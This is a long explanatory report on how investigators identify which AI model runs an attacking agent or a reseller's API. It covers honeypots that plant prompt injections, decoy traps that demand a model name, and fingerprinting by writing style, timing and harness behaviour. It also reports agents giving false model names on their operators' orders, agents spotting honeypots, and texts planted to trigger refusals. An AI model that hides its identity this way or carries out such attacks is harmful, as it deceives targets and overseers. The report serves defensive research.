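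Auditors conventionally reject a reseller when chance alone would produce such a gap less than 5% of the time, so about one honest reseller in twenty will fail. To check the test, Zhang and colleagues built three honest services and three that secretly used another model. The test wrongly flagged the honest ones in 4.67% of trials and missed the dishonest ones in 18.67%. A fingerprinting tool, which compares answers with those of known models, had lower error rates of 3% and 5%.

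Their audit of real services covered eight models at each of three popular shadow APIs. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.83%), the fingerprint pointed to a different model from the one ordered. Four of these pointed to another company's model. For example, answers sold as GPT-5 twice resembled GLM-4-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The other seven pointed to a related model from the same company, and in four of those the model was newer or larger than the one ordered. A reseller has no obvious reason to send a better model than the customer paid for, so careless routing or an error by the tool is a likelier explanation than fraud in those four cases.

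The equality test rejected 11 of the same 24 combinations on competition mathematics and 16 on graduate-level science questions, so the result depends partly on which questions the auditor asks. A service whose fingerprint matched could still behave differently. All three services appeared to supply the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet its accuracy on a medical exam was about 37% through them, compared with 83.82% through the official service. The cause is unknown, but Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* that changed settings can make a service fail this kind of test even when it runs the right model.

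Wu and colleagues ran a newer audit of 20 resellers offering GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model they chose 25 questions that it usually answers correctly and cheaper models often miss, and asked each question five times. Answers differed from the official ones for at least one model at seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price, and at two of the ten that charged that price or more. With so few resellers, the gap could be chance (p = 0.07). For Claude Opus 5 alone, 8 of the 20 differed. The worst of the eight got about 41% of its answers right, while the official service got all of them right.

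When the team repeated the audit 11 to 18 days later, the verdict changed for 7 of 35 combinations of reseller and model. Some of these changes may be noise, since nobody measured how often the official service would fail the test when compared with itself. Others may be real. If so, an operator's true statement about its model could become false within weeks.

A reseller can also replace only some of the answers. In simulations, Wu and colleagues mixed answers from the cheaper GPT-6 Luna into those of GPT-6 Astra. The test detected the substitution in only 4% of runs when a quarter of the answers came from Luna, and in 77.7% when half did. A bot that buys from such a reseller runs on more than one model, so its "powered by" claim would be true of some of its commands and false of others. Miao and colleagues add that a dishonest reseller may recognise an auditor's questions and send only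 those to the real model.

### Why a model cannot look up its own name

The agent may have written the profile itself, but asking the model does not get around these problems. An LLM produces text from its parameters, fixed in training, and from the text it is given. Neither contains the model's name unless somebody put it there. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) likewise write in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* that models do not know which model they are unless their developers teach them.

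Training text is a poor source for a model's own name, because people wrote most of it before the model had one. It contains many mentions of older, better-known assistants and, according to *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), probably also includes text those assistants wrote. Without other guidance, a model asked "What model are you?" is likely to give a well-known name.

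Distillation can have the same effect. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, and some do it with a competitor's. If the stronger model's outputs mention its name, the new model may learn to give that name as its own. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* found that Claude-related answers made up 32% of the samples in its strict scoring of Qwen-Max-0919, an Alibaba model.

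But a wrong name doesn't prove distillation. Li and colleagues compared the word patterns of models that misnamed themselves, found that they differed, and attributed the wrong names to hallucination, the tendency of LLMs to produce plausible but false text. This is good evidence that the models were not relabelled copies of other models, but weaker evidence against distillation, since a model could learn another's name from a small part of its training text and still write differently.

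The most direct source of a name is the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts, where developers often put the model's name. If a harness fills it in from the settings file, the agent will probably repeat whatever name the operator requested, regardless of which model is answering. The profile, the settings and the agent's answer would then agree, but all three would have the same source.

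Developers can also deliberately change how a model identifies itself. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, once appeared to name OpenAI as its developer. iFlytek denied that Spark was a copy and blamed shared training data. When Li and colleagues later tested Spark, it answered every question about its identity with the same introduction, which named iFlytek. A developer or operator could make a model give a false name in the same way.

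### How often models get it wrong

In a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, 7 of 27 models (26%) misidentified themselves at least once. The researchers asked each model up to 77 questions and stopped at its first wrong answer, so the 26% doesn't measure how often models made this mistake.

Models that reason before answering did better the following year. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four of them named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, but never the exact model. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't reason before answering, were easily confused. But *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 of 41 commercial models named the wrong developer.

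In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) hid questions about a model's identity inside puzzles, stories and pictures, and followed up when the model avoided answering. Across 16 models, the share of conversations in which the model directly claimed a false identity ranged from 0 to 82%, and most false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The rate was much lower for newer versions, falling from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for Kimi K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. These figures are rough, because another LLM judged every conversation and some prompts invited role play.

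Krishna and Jain expected models to do well when asked directly. Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) tested this in *CAPTA* by asking 25 current models "What model are you?" ten times each.

| Answer | Number out of 250 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model | 20 | 8.0% |
| The right generation or series | 32 | 12.8% |
| Only the maker or model family | 109 | 43.6% |
| A different model from the same maker | 26 | 10.4% |
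| A model from a different maker | 63 | 25.2% |

Only Gemini 3.7 Flash and MiniMax-M3 identified themselves exactly, and they did so in all 20 of their combined trials. In ten trials each, Claude Sonnet 5 always called itself GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash always called itself GPT-4o mini. A bot may therefore be wrong about its model even if it always gives the same name.

Yan and colleagues took the model name in each request as the correct answer, so if a service had substituted another model, they would have counted its truthful answer as an error. They also questioned the models on their own, whereas a working agent's harness may supply the model's name. The results therefore show how unreliably models identify themselves without help, but are weaker evidence of what an agent in a harness would write.

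Hackerbot-claw's profile gave an exact model version in the lower-case, hyphenated form that software uses in requests. Models rarely produce an exact version by themselves, so the name probably came from the settings, the system prompt or the operator.

### What an honest operator can vouch for

An honest operator knows which model the bot's harness requested, from which address, through which account and on what date. If the address belongs to the model's maker, these details are good evidence of which model answered, unless the maker switched to a fallback model or updated the model without announcing it. If the address belongs to a reseller, the operator can confirm only what the harness requested.

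If a quarter of honest operators who name a Claude Opus model bought from resellers like those that Wu and colleagues tested, and the 8 of 20 resellers whose answers differed had all replaced the model completely, a tenth of these operators' statements would be false. The quarter is an assumption, since nobody has measured how many operators use resellers, and the 20 were not a random sample. Some of the 8 may have changed only the settings, and the test may have missed replaced answers from some of the other 12.

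A reseller's receipts add little evidence of which model it runs. At all six services where Wu and colleagues could check account balances, the charges matched the reported usage at the listed prices to the cent. One of the six was a reseller that reported thousands more words of input than the official service did for identical requests and gave answers unlike the official ones.

A false model name is weak evidence that a bot's operator is dishonest. If investigators proved that hackerbot-claw had run on a different model from the one it named, they would still have to establish whether its operator knew.

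## Can a defender make an attacking agent reveal its model?

The target of an attack usually cannot question the attacker's operator. But the owner of a honeypot controls what every file contains, what input every service requests and how long it takes to respond, and can use those choices to get information that a visitor would not volunteer. Researchers have tried this on AI agents since 2024, at first only to find out whether a visitor was an AI.

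### Planted instructions and response times

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes decoy servers that Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, put on the internet to catch AI hackers. The servers imitated badly secured machines that accept logins over SSH, the standard way to control a remote computer. The researchers spread the servers over ten internet addresses in several countries, gave some official-looking names and made them easy to find on search engines that hackers use.

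Most visitors to such a server are ordinary bots that run a fixed list of commands. To separate LLM agents from these, Reworr and Volkov planted instructions in the server's greeting, its files and the output of common commands. One described a secret command that needed the name of the first US president. A fixed script cannot act on this instruction, so only an LLM or a person would type the answer. Reworr and Volkov then used response time to separate LLMs from people. Palisade's test agents, running on GPT-4o, typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while a person needs several seconds to read the text and type. Both tests are needed, because a person can pass the first and most of the ordinary bots also responded within 1.7 seconds.

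In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 interactions, and in eight of them the visitor followed a planted instruction. At least one of the eight was probably a person, because the gaps between commands often exceeded ten seconds. Another visitor had a median response time of 1.7 seconds and passed both tests. The researchers then tried and failed to make it reveal its system prompt, which might have named the model or the goal.

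By December 2025 the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16.6 million interactions, 14 visitors that had followed a planted instruction and three that had also answered quickly. The detection rate had not risen. But the count includes only agents that obey text on a stranger's server, and developers increasingly train models to ignore such text. A falling rate could therefore mean fewer AI attackers or ones that are harder to trick. Reworr's *Hunting for AI Hackers* adds that more advanced attackers may be pursuing valuable targets and ignoring ordinary decoys, and lists measuring the method's accuracy as future work.

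Amazon Web Services (AWS) applied similar logic in 2026 without planting any instruction. One of its decoys offered tools that AWS had invented for the purpose. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* reports that a visitor read the tools' descriptions and correctly used one to steal decoy credentials 348 milliseconds later, about a fifth of the time Palisade's test agents took. The visitor carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error, and its longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when it changed strategy. AWS argues that a person would have needed hours to understand the tools, and that a fixed script, though fast enough, could not have used tools its author had never seen.

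Boursorama's *Cyberattaques : les IA des entreprises, nouvelle cible privilégiée des pirates, selon AWS* reports that AWS concluded "with moderate confidence" that the program was acting autonomously. The evidence that an LLM was choosing the steps is better than anything published about hackerbot-claw, because a script could also have produced that bot's 11-second and 59-second intervals. However, the evidence does not show which LLM was acting.

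### Why the target cannot simply ask

Researchers can identify a model fairly easily when they can question it and read its replies. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese) told 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy, using as few as eight questions. The target of an attack has no such access. If an agent reads a web page, reasons about it for a minute and then tries a password, the target records only two requests a minute apart.

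Some decoys avoid this limit by posing as the attacker's AI model. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that the security company Symantec ran a fake unprotected AI service that summer. Attackers looking for other people's models to run their agents on sent it their entire working prompt, with about 74 tool definitions and permission to work for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. That autumn, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, agents running on Artex, an open-source attack-testing harness, sent their working memory to Amazon decoys posing as an LLM gateway.

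These captures show the operator's full instructions, which a target would otherwise never see. But an agent that runs on whichever exposed model it finds has no fixed model to identify, and during that exchange the decoy was acting as its model.

A defender could also read the harness's settings directly by planting files that run code on the attacker's machine when the agent opens them. Pasquini and colleagues consider this a form of hacking back and exclude it from their method, which uses only what reaches the target.

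### A decoy that wants a name before it opens

The Shibboleth system takes its name from a story in the Book of Judges in which people gave away their origins by how they pronounced a word. Each of its traps is a working service that holds something an attacker wants, and the agent must supply information to get it. The request looks like an ordinary step in the service's procedure, so the agent has a reason to answer.

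One trap is an MCP server that appears to hold access keys for a set of electricity substations. MCP has an optional feature that lets a server have the client's model generate text. The trap requires the client to support this feature and to state which model it would use, giving the identifier the provider uses to route requests. It rejects obvious placeholders and the names of old models. It never shows an example of an acceptable answer, because agents copy examples almost every time.

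An agent that gets past this step must then write short documents, such as an operator's log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. The trap rejects any text that is under 80 characters or that it has already received. In one recorded run, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, opened a session in OpenClaw after eight seconds under its true name. It was also fairly open about its purpose, naming its client software "netherby-recon" (Netherby was the fictional target, and "recon" is short for reconnaissance). When the trap rejected a commit message as too short, Kimi K3 wrote a longer one. It had its keys after 62 seconds and five accepted documents. For the next substation, it sent the same documents with the site name changed.

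Another trap is a fake approval desk that uses A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, and asks for the model, the harness and a change plan filed in sections. A third, a fake SSH server, refuses the first two complete declarations on each connection because what an agent tries after a refusal is also informative. A fourth identifies only the harness and asks no questions.

### How well a request separates models

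Pasquini and colleagues call any point at which the attacker must supply something a gate, and score it by its discriminative power:

δ(g) = average over pairs of different configurations of TV(g(A), g(B))

Here a configuration is a model and its harness, and g(A) is the probability distribution of configuration A's answers at gate g. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities.

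Suppose one model fills in a username field with "admin" 80% of the time and "root" 20% of the time, while another uses each half the time. The probabilities differ by 0.3 for each username, so the distance, half the sum of these differences, is 0.3. An observer who initially considers the two models equally likely can identify the right one from a single login at most 65% of the time, which is (1 + 0.3) / 2. If the distance were 0, the login would give no information, corresponding to a likelihood ratio of 1 in the odds formula. If it were 1, the models would never give the same answer, so one login would be enough to tell which was acting.

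The measure is an average over pairs of models, so a high score can hide a pair that the gate cannot tell apart. Fifteen models form 105 pairs. A gate that separated 104 pairs perfectly but could not distinguish two sister models would still score 0.99, and it would be useless to someone who needed to know which of those two was attacking.

Nobody can calculate δ for a real gate, because the full range of answers from each model is unknown, so the researchers estimated it by experiment. Claude Opus 5 designed a trap, agents running on five models attacked it three times each, and another LLM tried to sort the recordings by attacker without being told which model made each one. The researchers also had each attacking agent interviewed afterwards about whether it had suspected a decoy and why it behaved as it did. An agent then revised the trap, and the cycle began again.

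The researchers tuned the traps on the five models they had found hardest to identify, out of the same 15 they later used to test the finished traps. The results may therefore be somewhat better than they would be for 15 new models.

### Fifteen models, seven tasks

Pasquini and colleagues' main evaluation covered 15 models that people use heavily or that attackers have used in known incidents. They ran 14 of them in three popular harnesses, Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode, and Claude Opus 5 only in Claude Code. Each pairing of model and harness made six simulated attacks on each trap. Each attack had one of seven goals, such as finding weaknesses, collecting passwords, copying sensitive data or getting in unnoticed, and each goal had five wordings.

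Agents gave a model name in 95% of runs, and more than once in most runs. They gave at least one false name in 32% of runs, although nobody had told them to conceal anything. The false names were mostly retired models, company names and placeholders. On the MCP trap, 13 of the 15 models claimed at some point to be a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 12 claimed to be GPT-4o. A Grok 4.6 agent sent 123 handshakes under 69 spellings and gave its true name only once.

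The agent's first answer named the right model in 76% of runs. The researchers instead took the first valid name, meaning one that has the right form, refers to a real LLM and is not on a list of names that agents often give falsely. This was right in 89% of runs, nearly every run in which the agent gave its true name at all. But the rule can never give the right answer when the attacker really uses one of the listed models.

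The 89% is far above the 8% that Yan and colleagues found, probably because they asked a model on its own what it was, whereas the trap prompts a working agent for its provider's name for the model. That name is a line in the harness's settings, so an honest answer shows only which model the harness requested, and a reseller may have supplied a different one.

### Reading the text instead

When an agent gives no usable name, Shibboleth compares the agent's writing with that of known models. It cuts each document into strings of two to five characters within words, and weights their counts to favour strings that are common in that document and rare in others. It then averages the weighted counts over everything the agent wrote in the run. Shibboleth holds a template for each known model, which is the average for that model's earlier attacks, and picks the model whose template is most similar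 to the new run.

The table gives the share of runs in which each method picked the right model, when the classifier had examples of the same models, harnesses and goals.

| Evidence | MCP server | A2A approval desk | SSH server |
|---|---|---|---|
| First valid name | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Written text alone | 45% | 54% | No documents collected |
| Valid name, otherwise text | 91% | 92% | 84% |

Text alone identifies the model about half the time, well above the 7% expected from random guessing among 15 models. Accuracy varies widely by model, from 81% of runs for Grok 4.6 to 21% for GLM-5.3. Adding text to the declared name raised accuracy by only two or three percentage points, because the attacker's name for its model was usually available already. The combined method stayed 90% to 92% accurate when the researchers withheld all examples of one harness or one goal from the classifier, so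 it does not depend on knowing what the attacker wants or which software runs the model.

The text classifier from Pasquini and colleagues can identify only models it already has samples from. They call it open-set because adding a model takes only a few sample attacks and no retraining. As they describe it, though, the classifier always picks the nearest template, which makes it closed-set in the usual sense for fingerprinting tests. It would give an unfamiliar model the name of a familiar one. Only the declared name can identify a model that the defender has never tested.

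### Identifying the harness

Harnesses leave little trace in an agent's prose, but they differ in how they handle a model's commands. Pasquini and colleagues read the source code of about twenty harnesses to find their defaults, then built a trap that tests three of those defaults.

The trap poses as a controller for software updates, and its log appears to leak three credentials in different formats: two signed tokens and a password in a web address. Some harnesses hide secrets before the model sees them. Hermes Agent shortens both tokens but leaves the password alone. OpenClaw hides the password and only one of the tokens, while OpenCode and Claude Code hide nothing. If the agent tries to log in with a shortened credential, that identifies the harness that shortened it, even if the model didn't notice the change.

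The trap also waits 150 seconds before answering one request. Some harnesses cut off a slow command after a fixed time, while others let it run and return control to the model. Finally, the trap's instructions call for checks on several machines, which some harnesses run all at once and others run one at a time. A few unusual defaults are enough to pick out a harness that has never attacked the trap before.

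The method named the right harness in 92% of runs. The published percentages fit 66 correct answers in 72 runs. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code accounted for 27 of those runs, and the method was right in 26 of them. For the other three harnesses, it was right in 40 of 45 runs, or 89%. In 32 runs the evidence allowed only one harness, which was always the right one. In most of the other runs the evidence was weaker, because signs such as time limits and parallel commands can also come from the model. All six errors came from this weaker evidence or from very short sessions.

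Asking agents to name their harness was somewhat less accurate than the probes, at 85% on the approval desk and 81% on the SSH server. The probes also rely on the software's behavior and need no statement from the agent, although an operator could change the result by editing the harness's settings. Knowing the harness does not reveal the model, but it can contradict a claim. A trap of this kind is one of the few ways a target could have checked BoostSecurity's unsupported statement that hackerbot-claw ran on OpenClaw.

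### Agents under orders to lie

None of the agents so far had a reason to hide its model, but an operator can instruct an agent to give a false name. Pasquini and colleagues tested this on the approval desk with six of their models and one goal, getting into the system. They instructed each agent in its system prompt never to reveal its model and to answer with a particular false name. The three false names they used belonged to real models that were not among the 15.

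The agents complied in 92% of the runs, giving the false name, and gave their own name in the other 8%. The table shows how this affected each method.

| Method | No instruction | Instruction to give a false name |
|---|---|---|
| First valid name | 95% | 8% |
| Written text alone | 81% | 77% |
| Valid name, otherwise text | 100% | 8% |
| Valid name only if the defender has a template for it, otherwise text | 100% | 79% |

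The declared name went from the best evidence to almost none, because the name of a plausible current model passes every check that catches a placeholder. The combined method did just as badly, since it uses the text only when there is no name. The text remained almost as useful as before, because an agent with a false name still writes in its usual way, at least when nobody has told it to write differently.

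This is the most relevant result available for a bot like hackerbot-claw, because it suggests that an agent will almost always give whatever name its operator tells it to. However, the experiment measures only how reliably agents obey such an instruction, not how many operators would give one.

The 77% for text is probably higher than text would achieve in general. In the main experiment, text identified these same six models in about 53% of runs on average. In the test with false names, all the agents had the same goal, five of the six ran in the same harness, and the classifier had examples from every model, harness and goal. The small drop from 81% to 77% is better evidence than either figure alone. It suggests that giving a false name does little to disguise an agent's writing.

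### Would the repair survive a better lie?

The last row of the table shows the researchers' proposed fix, in which the defender believes a declared name only if it has a template for that model, and otherwise relies on the text. Accuracy against the lying agents rises from 8% to 79%, as one would expect if the method is always right for the 8% that told the truth and right 77% of the time for the rest.

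But the repair works here because all three false names came from outside the 15 models. The experiment did not test a false name from among the 15. The defender would have had a template for that name, so the rule would have accepted it, and accuracy would presumably have fallen back to about 8%. An operator who wants to shift blame has good reason to name a well-known model, and defenders are most likely to have templates for well-known models.

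A defender could do better by comparing the declared name with the classifier's guess. Suppose the classifier is right 54% of the time, as on the approval desk in the main experiment, and its errors fall evenly on the other 14 models. It will then pick the declared model 54% of the time if the name is true and about 3% of the time if it is false, so a match is about 16 times as likely for a true name. A defender who had given the claim a 30% chance of being true would raise that to about 88% after a match and lower it to about 17% after a mismatch.

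The assumption about errors favors the defender, because real errors cluster on related models. A DeepSeek agent that claimed to be a different DeepSeek model would be harder to catch than one that claimed to be Claude. An unfamiliar model might also happen to write like the one it names, and an operator could try to change the writing as well as the name. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), which identifies models from how they solve coding tasks, leaves deliberate imitation of a known model to future work and recommends measuring how often an impostor is accepted under the name it imitates. Until someone measures this, a match between name and style is good evidence that the operator has not changed only the name, but its value is unknown when the operator may have imitated the style too.

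### Asking by planted instruction

Pasquini and colleagues also tested whether the older approach worked as well. They built four versions of the MCP server: the trap itself, a plain server that didn't ask for a name, and two servers with a planted instruction asking the visiting AI to report its model and harness to a certain address. One of these two addressed the agent as Mixtral, an older model from the French company Mistral. Five models attacked each version three times.

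The trap revealed the agent's true model in 14 of 15 runs, while the planted instructions revealed it in none of 30. Agents sent reports to the address 27 times, but these were empty, named a placeholder or repeated the false name Mixtral from the instruction.

The planted text also alerted agents to the decoy. The researchers excluded 20 runs in which agents had found the word "trap" in the laboratory machine's name. In the remaining 21 runs with planted text, every agent recognised the text as prompt injection during the attack, and 12 concluded that the machine was a honeypot. One warned its operator that the address existed to collect AI fingerprints. None of the nine agents that encountered the compulsory model field treated it as hostile at the time, though two mentioned it when interviewed afterwards.

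This was one published planted instruction, copied unchanged from an earlier benchmark, and it closely resembles the wording that had fooled GPT-4o in Palisade's tests two years before. A newly written one might work better. Pasquini and colleagues expect that improving such an instruction enough would lead to something like their own gate, a request that comes from the protocol and contains no instruction to the AI.

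Planted text can still stop an attacking agent. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) describes tests by Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, of short texts meant to trigger a model's own safety refusals. Claude Opus 4.8 took full control of a simulated company network in 93% of ordinary runs and in none where it had read such a text. Across five models, agents completed at least one line of attack in 91% of ordinary runs and 15% of runs with the planted text. The defender only needs the agent to stop, and a refusal doesn't include the model's name. Tracebit did not test models with their safety training removed, which are an obvious choice for an attacker.

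### From simulated attackers to real ones

All of Shibboleth's accuracy figures come from attacks that the researchers launched themselves, from fresh machines on a private network, using known harness versions. Real operators write their own instructions, modify their harnesses and may run several models in one attack. Real traps would also face agents that look for them. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment in which Rouxii, an AI attack-testing tool, correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed warning signs, and in 19% without the list. Pasquini's team has published its code and expects any particular trap to lose its effect as attackers learn about it, so the team automated the design of new ones.

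Another limitation is that the researchers could include few of the most capable commercial models, because these refused the attack tasks. They could test Claude Opus 5 only because Anthropic admits some security researchers to a programme with looser restrictions. They ran it in a single harness and only a few times, so there is little evidence about Claude, the model family that hackerbot-claw named. A criminal who had got past a leading model's refusals would also have given it unusual instructions, and nobody has measured how these would affect its writing.

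A small trial on the open internet has recorded real attacks. In one, the trap identified the attacker as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. The researchers had tested neither the model nor the harness, and they could not confirm the identification because they had no access to the attacker's machine. If it was correct, the repaired rule would have mislabeled the agent, because the defender had no template for DeepSeek-V4.1. The rule would have discarded the agent's true statement and named whichever of the 15 models wrote most like it.

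## Can a model be recognised from how it behaves?

Models act differently, so an agent's actions may help identify its model even if it lies about the model or never names one. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* describes how three models, working in the same harness, repaired a function that mishandled text containing only spaces. DeepSeek V4-Pro looked at the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 read the file again after editing it. MiniMax M3 explained itself between steps, looked at related code and ran the tests.

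A single run is weak evidence of how a model behaves, because the same model may work differently the next time. Researchers therefore run each candidate model many times on the same kind of task and turn the record of each run into a list of numbers, such as the average pause between actions or the frequency of a word. They use these numbers to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to tell the candidates apart. Given a new record, the classifier picks the candidate whose examples are most similar.

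### Evidence that an agent leaves unprompted

The target of a break-in mostly sees the attacker's commands. Trace identifies an attacking agent's model family from the commands the agent runs on a honeypot. It picked the right family out of seven in 98% of sessions, compared with about 14% for random guessing.

The seven models each came from a different family, so Trace was never tested on telling apart models from the same family. All the sessions also used the same task, in one scenario styled like a hacking contest. Trace may have learned how each model behaves in that scenario, which could differ from how it behaves elsewhere.

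Websites can record behaviour in more detail than a list of commands. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer questions on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon through the same browser harness. A small script in each page recorded clicks, key presses, scrolling and page changes to the millisecond. The researchers calculated 41 numbers from each visit, including the time before the first action, the spread of click positions and how far the agent scrolled before leaving a page.

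They report their results as F1 scores. Precision is the share of visits labelled as a given model that really came from it, and recall is the share of that model's visits that received the label. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier that labelled every visitor as Claude would have perfect recall for Claude, but with 14 equally common models its precision would be 1/14 and its F1 only about 13%.

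The study's headline score of 96% is for one easily recognised model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of questions. Averaged over all 14 models, the best type of classifier scored 73% to 79%, depending on the tasks. It scored 66% to 75% on Claude Opus 4.6, a close relative of the model that hackerbot-claw named. Random guessing among 14 models would score about 7%, so these are good results for such thin evidence, but the classifier still makes many mistakes.

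The most useful signals were about tempo, such as how much the pauses between actions varied. Tempo is risky to rely on because it depends on the computers that run the model as well as on the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues changed the software that served three of the models and the scores remained high, but they did not vary the processor type or server location. An attacker's traffic may also take indirect routes that add delays.

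Network connections provide a different kind of evidence. In the handshake that opens an encrypted connection, a program sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, which depends on its networking software. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) combined handshake data with the timing of requests, the extra fields that browsers send with each request, and mouse and keyboard behaviour. On a website built for the study, its classifier separated six agent products, human visitors and traditional crawlers with 100% accuracy. Claude's and Gemini's agents looked almost identical at the network level and differed mainly in their mouse and keyboard behaviour. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Bouhenniche and colleagues, 2026) also combines several layers of evidence to expose web agents.

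Three of the products that Kang and colleagues tested (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern) ran on GPT-5.4 mini, so the classifier must have told them apart by their harnesses. A perfect score on this test therefore does not show whether network evidence can identify a model. In the Trivy case, Aqua compared user agents, which are a simple version of the same evidence. Such evidence helps to separate attackers but could not test the claim to be Claude.

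An agent's wording can help identify its model. White and colleagues had an LLM "detective" hold ordinary conversations with agents built on six models, covering 70 topics such as customer support and negotiation. A classifier using word counts and stylistic features such as punctuation identified the model with 98% accuracy after a few turns. The six included two sizes of the same OpenAI open-weight model, but none of the leading commercial models of 2026. Pasquini and colleagues used text that agents wrote during attacks and identified the model correctly about half the time from wording alone, choosing among 15 candidates.

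White and colleagues also tested whether a program could tell if two conversations came from the same agent, without prior examples of that agent. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen matching pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-matching pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On instructions the program had never seen, the AUC was 0.77 for one pair of conversations and 0.94 when the researchers combined 50 conversations per agent. On real conversations between suspected scammers and a decoy victim, it was 0.87. This method could link several attacks to one agent without identifying the model behind any of them.

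### Methods that set the agent a task

Investigators learn more when they can choose the agent's tasks. LIDAR, the system in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, gives a coding agent three small repair jobs, each in two versions. The jobs show whether the agent tests its own work, how it reacts when the first test run fails with a temporary error, and what it does when a test contradicts its instructions. LIDAR turns the six runs into 272 numbers and compares them with 15 earlier sets of runs from each candidate model, all in the same harness.

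LIDAR chose among 24 candidates from eight families. They included four GPT models and four Claude models, so this was a harder test than Trace's. LIDAR's first choice was right 91.4% of the time in OpenCode, 96.3% in mini-swe-agent and 98.9% in OpenHands. The same team adapted LLMmap to work through these harnesses, but it was right only 45% to 57% of the time, far less often than when its developers questioned models directly. LLMmap's developers might have adapted it better, but the harness clearly changes the answers it relies on.

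*AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) infers which model an agent runs on from how it responds to copying errors. A model reads and writes text in chunks called tokens, and each model family divides text differently. The auditor tells the agent to copy an awkward string, such as one containing an invisible character, into a tool that rejects badly formed input. Some models copy it incorrectly, and the tool returns an error message. One model may then cut the string short and fail again, while another rewrites the odd character in a form the tool accepts. The method uses earlier runs to estimate how likely each candidate model is to follow one kind of repair with another, then picks the candidate for which the whole sequence of repairs is most probable.

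The repairs matter because related models often divide text in the same way. The first error alone could not separate the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, but adding the repairs raised accuracy from 50% to 93%. Across all six candidates, AgentTrace was right 65.2% of the time with one string, 92.8% with 10 and 96.0% with 50. All six models were from 2024 and ran in a single harness. A harness that tidies up text before passing it to a tool would remove much of the signal.

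Neither system suits the target of an attack, because the attacker's agent takes its jobs from its operator, not from the target. They would be more useful to an honest operator who wants to check which model a reseller supplies. Investigators who had obtained an attacker's working account could also use them until the account was closed.

Yan and colleagues built CAPTA, a system that lets someone who doesn't control an agent question it to help identify its model. CAPTA imitates the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, so an agent trying to reach a page has a reason to answer. Its puzzles are multiple-choice questions with no right answer. Asked 20 times for a colour of the rainbow, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 always chose blue, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Flash always chose red. Asked for an African animal, Luna always chose the giraffe and Sonnet 5 chose the elephant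 18 times out of 20. An agent that answers "blue" and "elephant" is therefore much more likely to be Sonnet 5 than any of the other three.

Answers to ten such questions identified the model from among 25 with 99.0% average accuracy. Yan and colleagues then ran seven of the models in each of four widely used agents. Every combination completed the puzzles, and 30 answers identified the model with 99.7% accuracy. They built CAPTA to show how a hostile website could tailor its attack to the visitor's model, but a honeypot could ask the same questions. The agents were doing ordinary tasks, such as checking the weather, and nobody has shown that an attacking agent would answer as readily.

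### Away from the conditions of the test

Most of these scores come from new runs under the same conditions as the examples. An investigator rarely knows the attacker's harness or instructions, and the model may not be one of the candidates.

| Method | Tested on attacks? | New harness or task | Model not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | Yes, one simulated scenario | Not tested | Not tested |
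| Lugoloobi and colleagues | No, ordinary browsing | Near chance in a new harness; average F1 of 41% to 56% on new tasks | Usually better than chance |
| White and colleagues | Linked real scam conversations | Linked agents with unseen instructions | Can link them but not name them |
| LIDAR | No, code repairs | Needs examples from each harness | Wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of the time |
| AgentTrace | No, copying jobs | One fixed harness | Left to future work |
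| CAPTA | No, ordinary errands | Stayed accurate in four harnesses and across tasks | Tested separately |

The classifier in Lugoloobi and colleagues' study did much worse on new tasks, even when they were very similar to the ones it was trained on. The study used two sets of questions, both answered by browsing Wikipedia. When trained and tested on the same set, the classifier recognised Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B with an F1 above 90% on either set. When it was trained on one set and tested on the other, its F1 for that model fell below 2%. Scores for other models fell less, and training on a mix of examples from several tasks on a site restored good results.

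Changing the harness reduced performance even more. A classifier trained on one browser harness did little better than guessing on another, though training on examples from both brought the average F1 back to between 74% and 81%. The harness also affects how coding agents behave. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) found that ten coding agents can be identified from the procedures they follow, and *Who Is Behind the Harness?* cites its finding that the same model behaves quite differently in different harnesses. An investigator should therefore identify the harness before trusting a name for the model. Shibboleth's harness trap could help with that, but the other methods assume the harness is already known.

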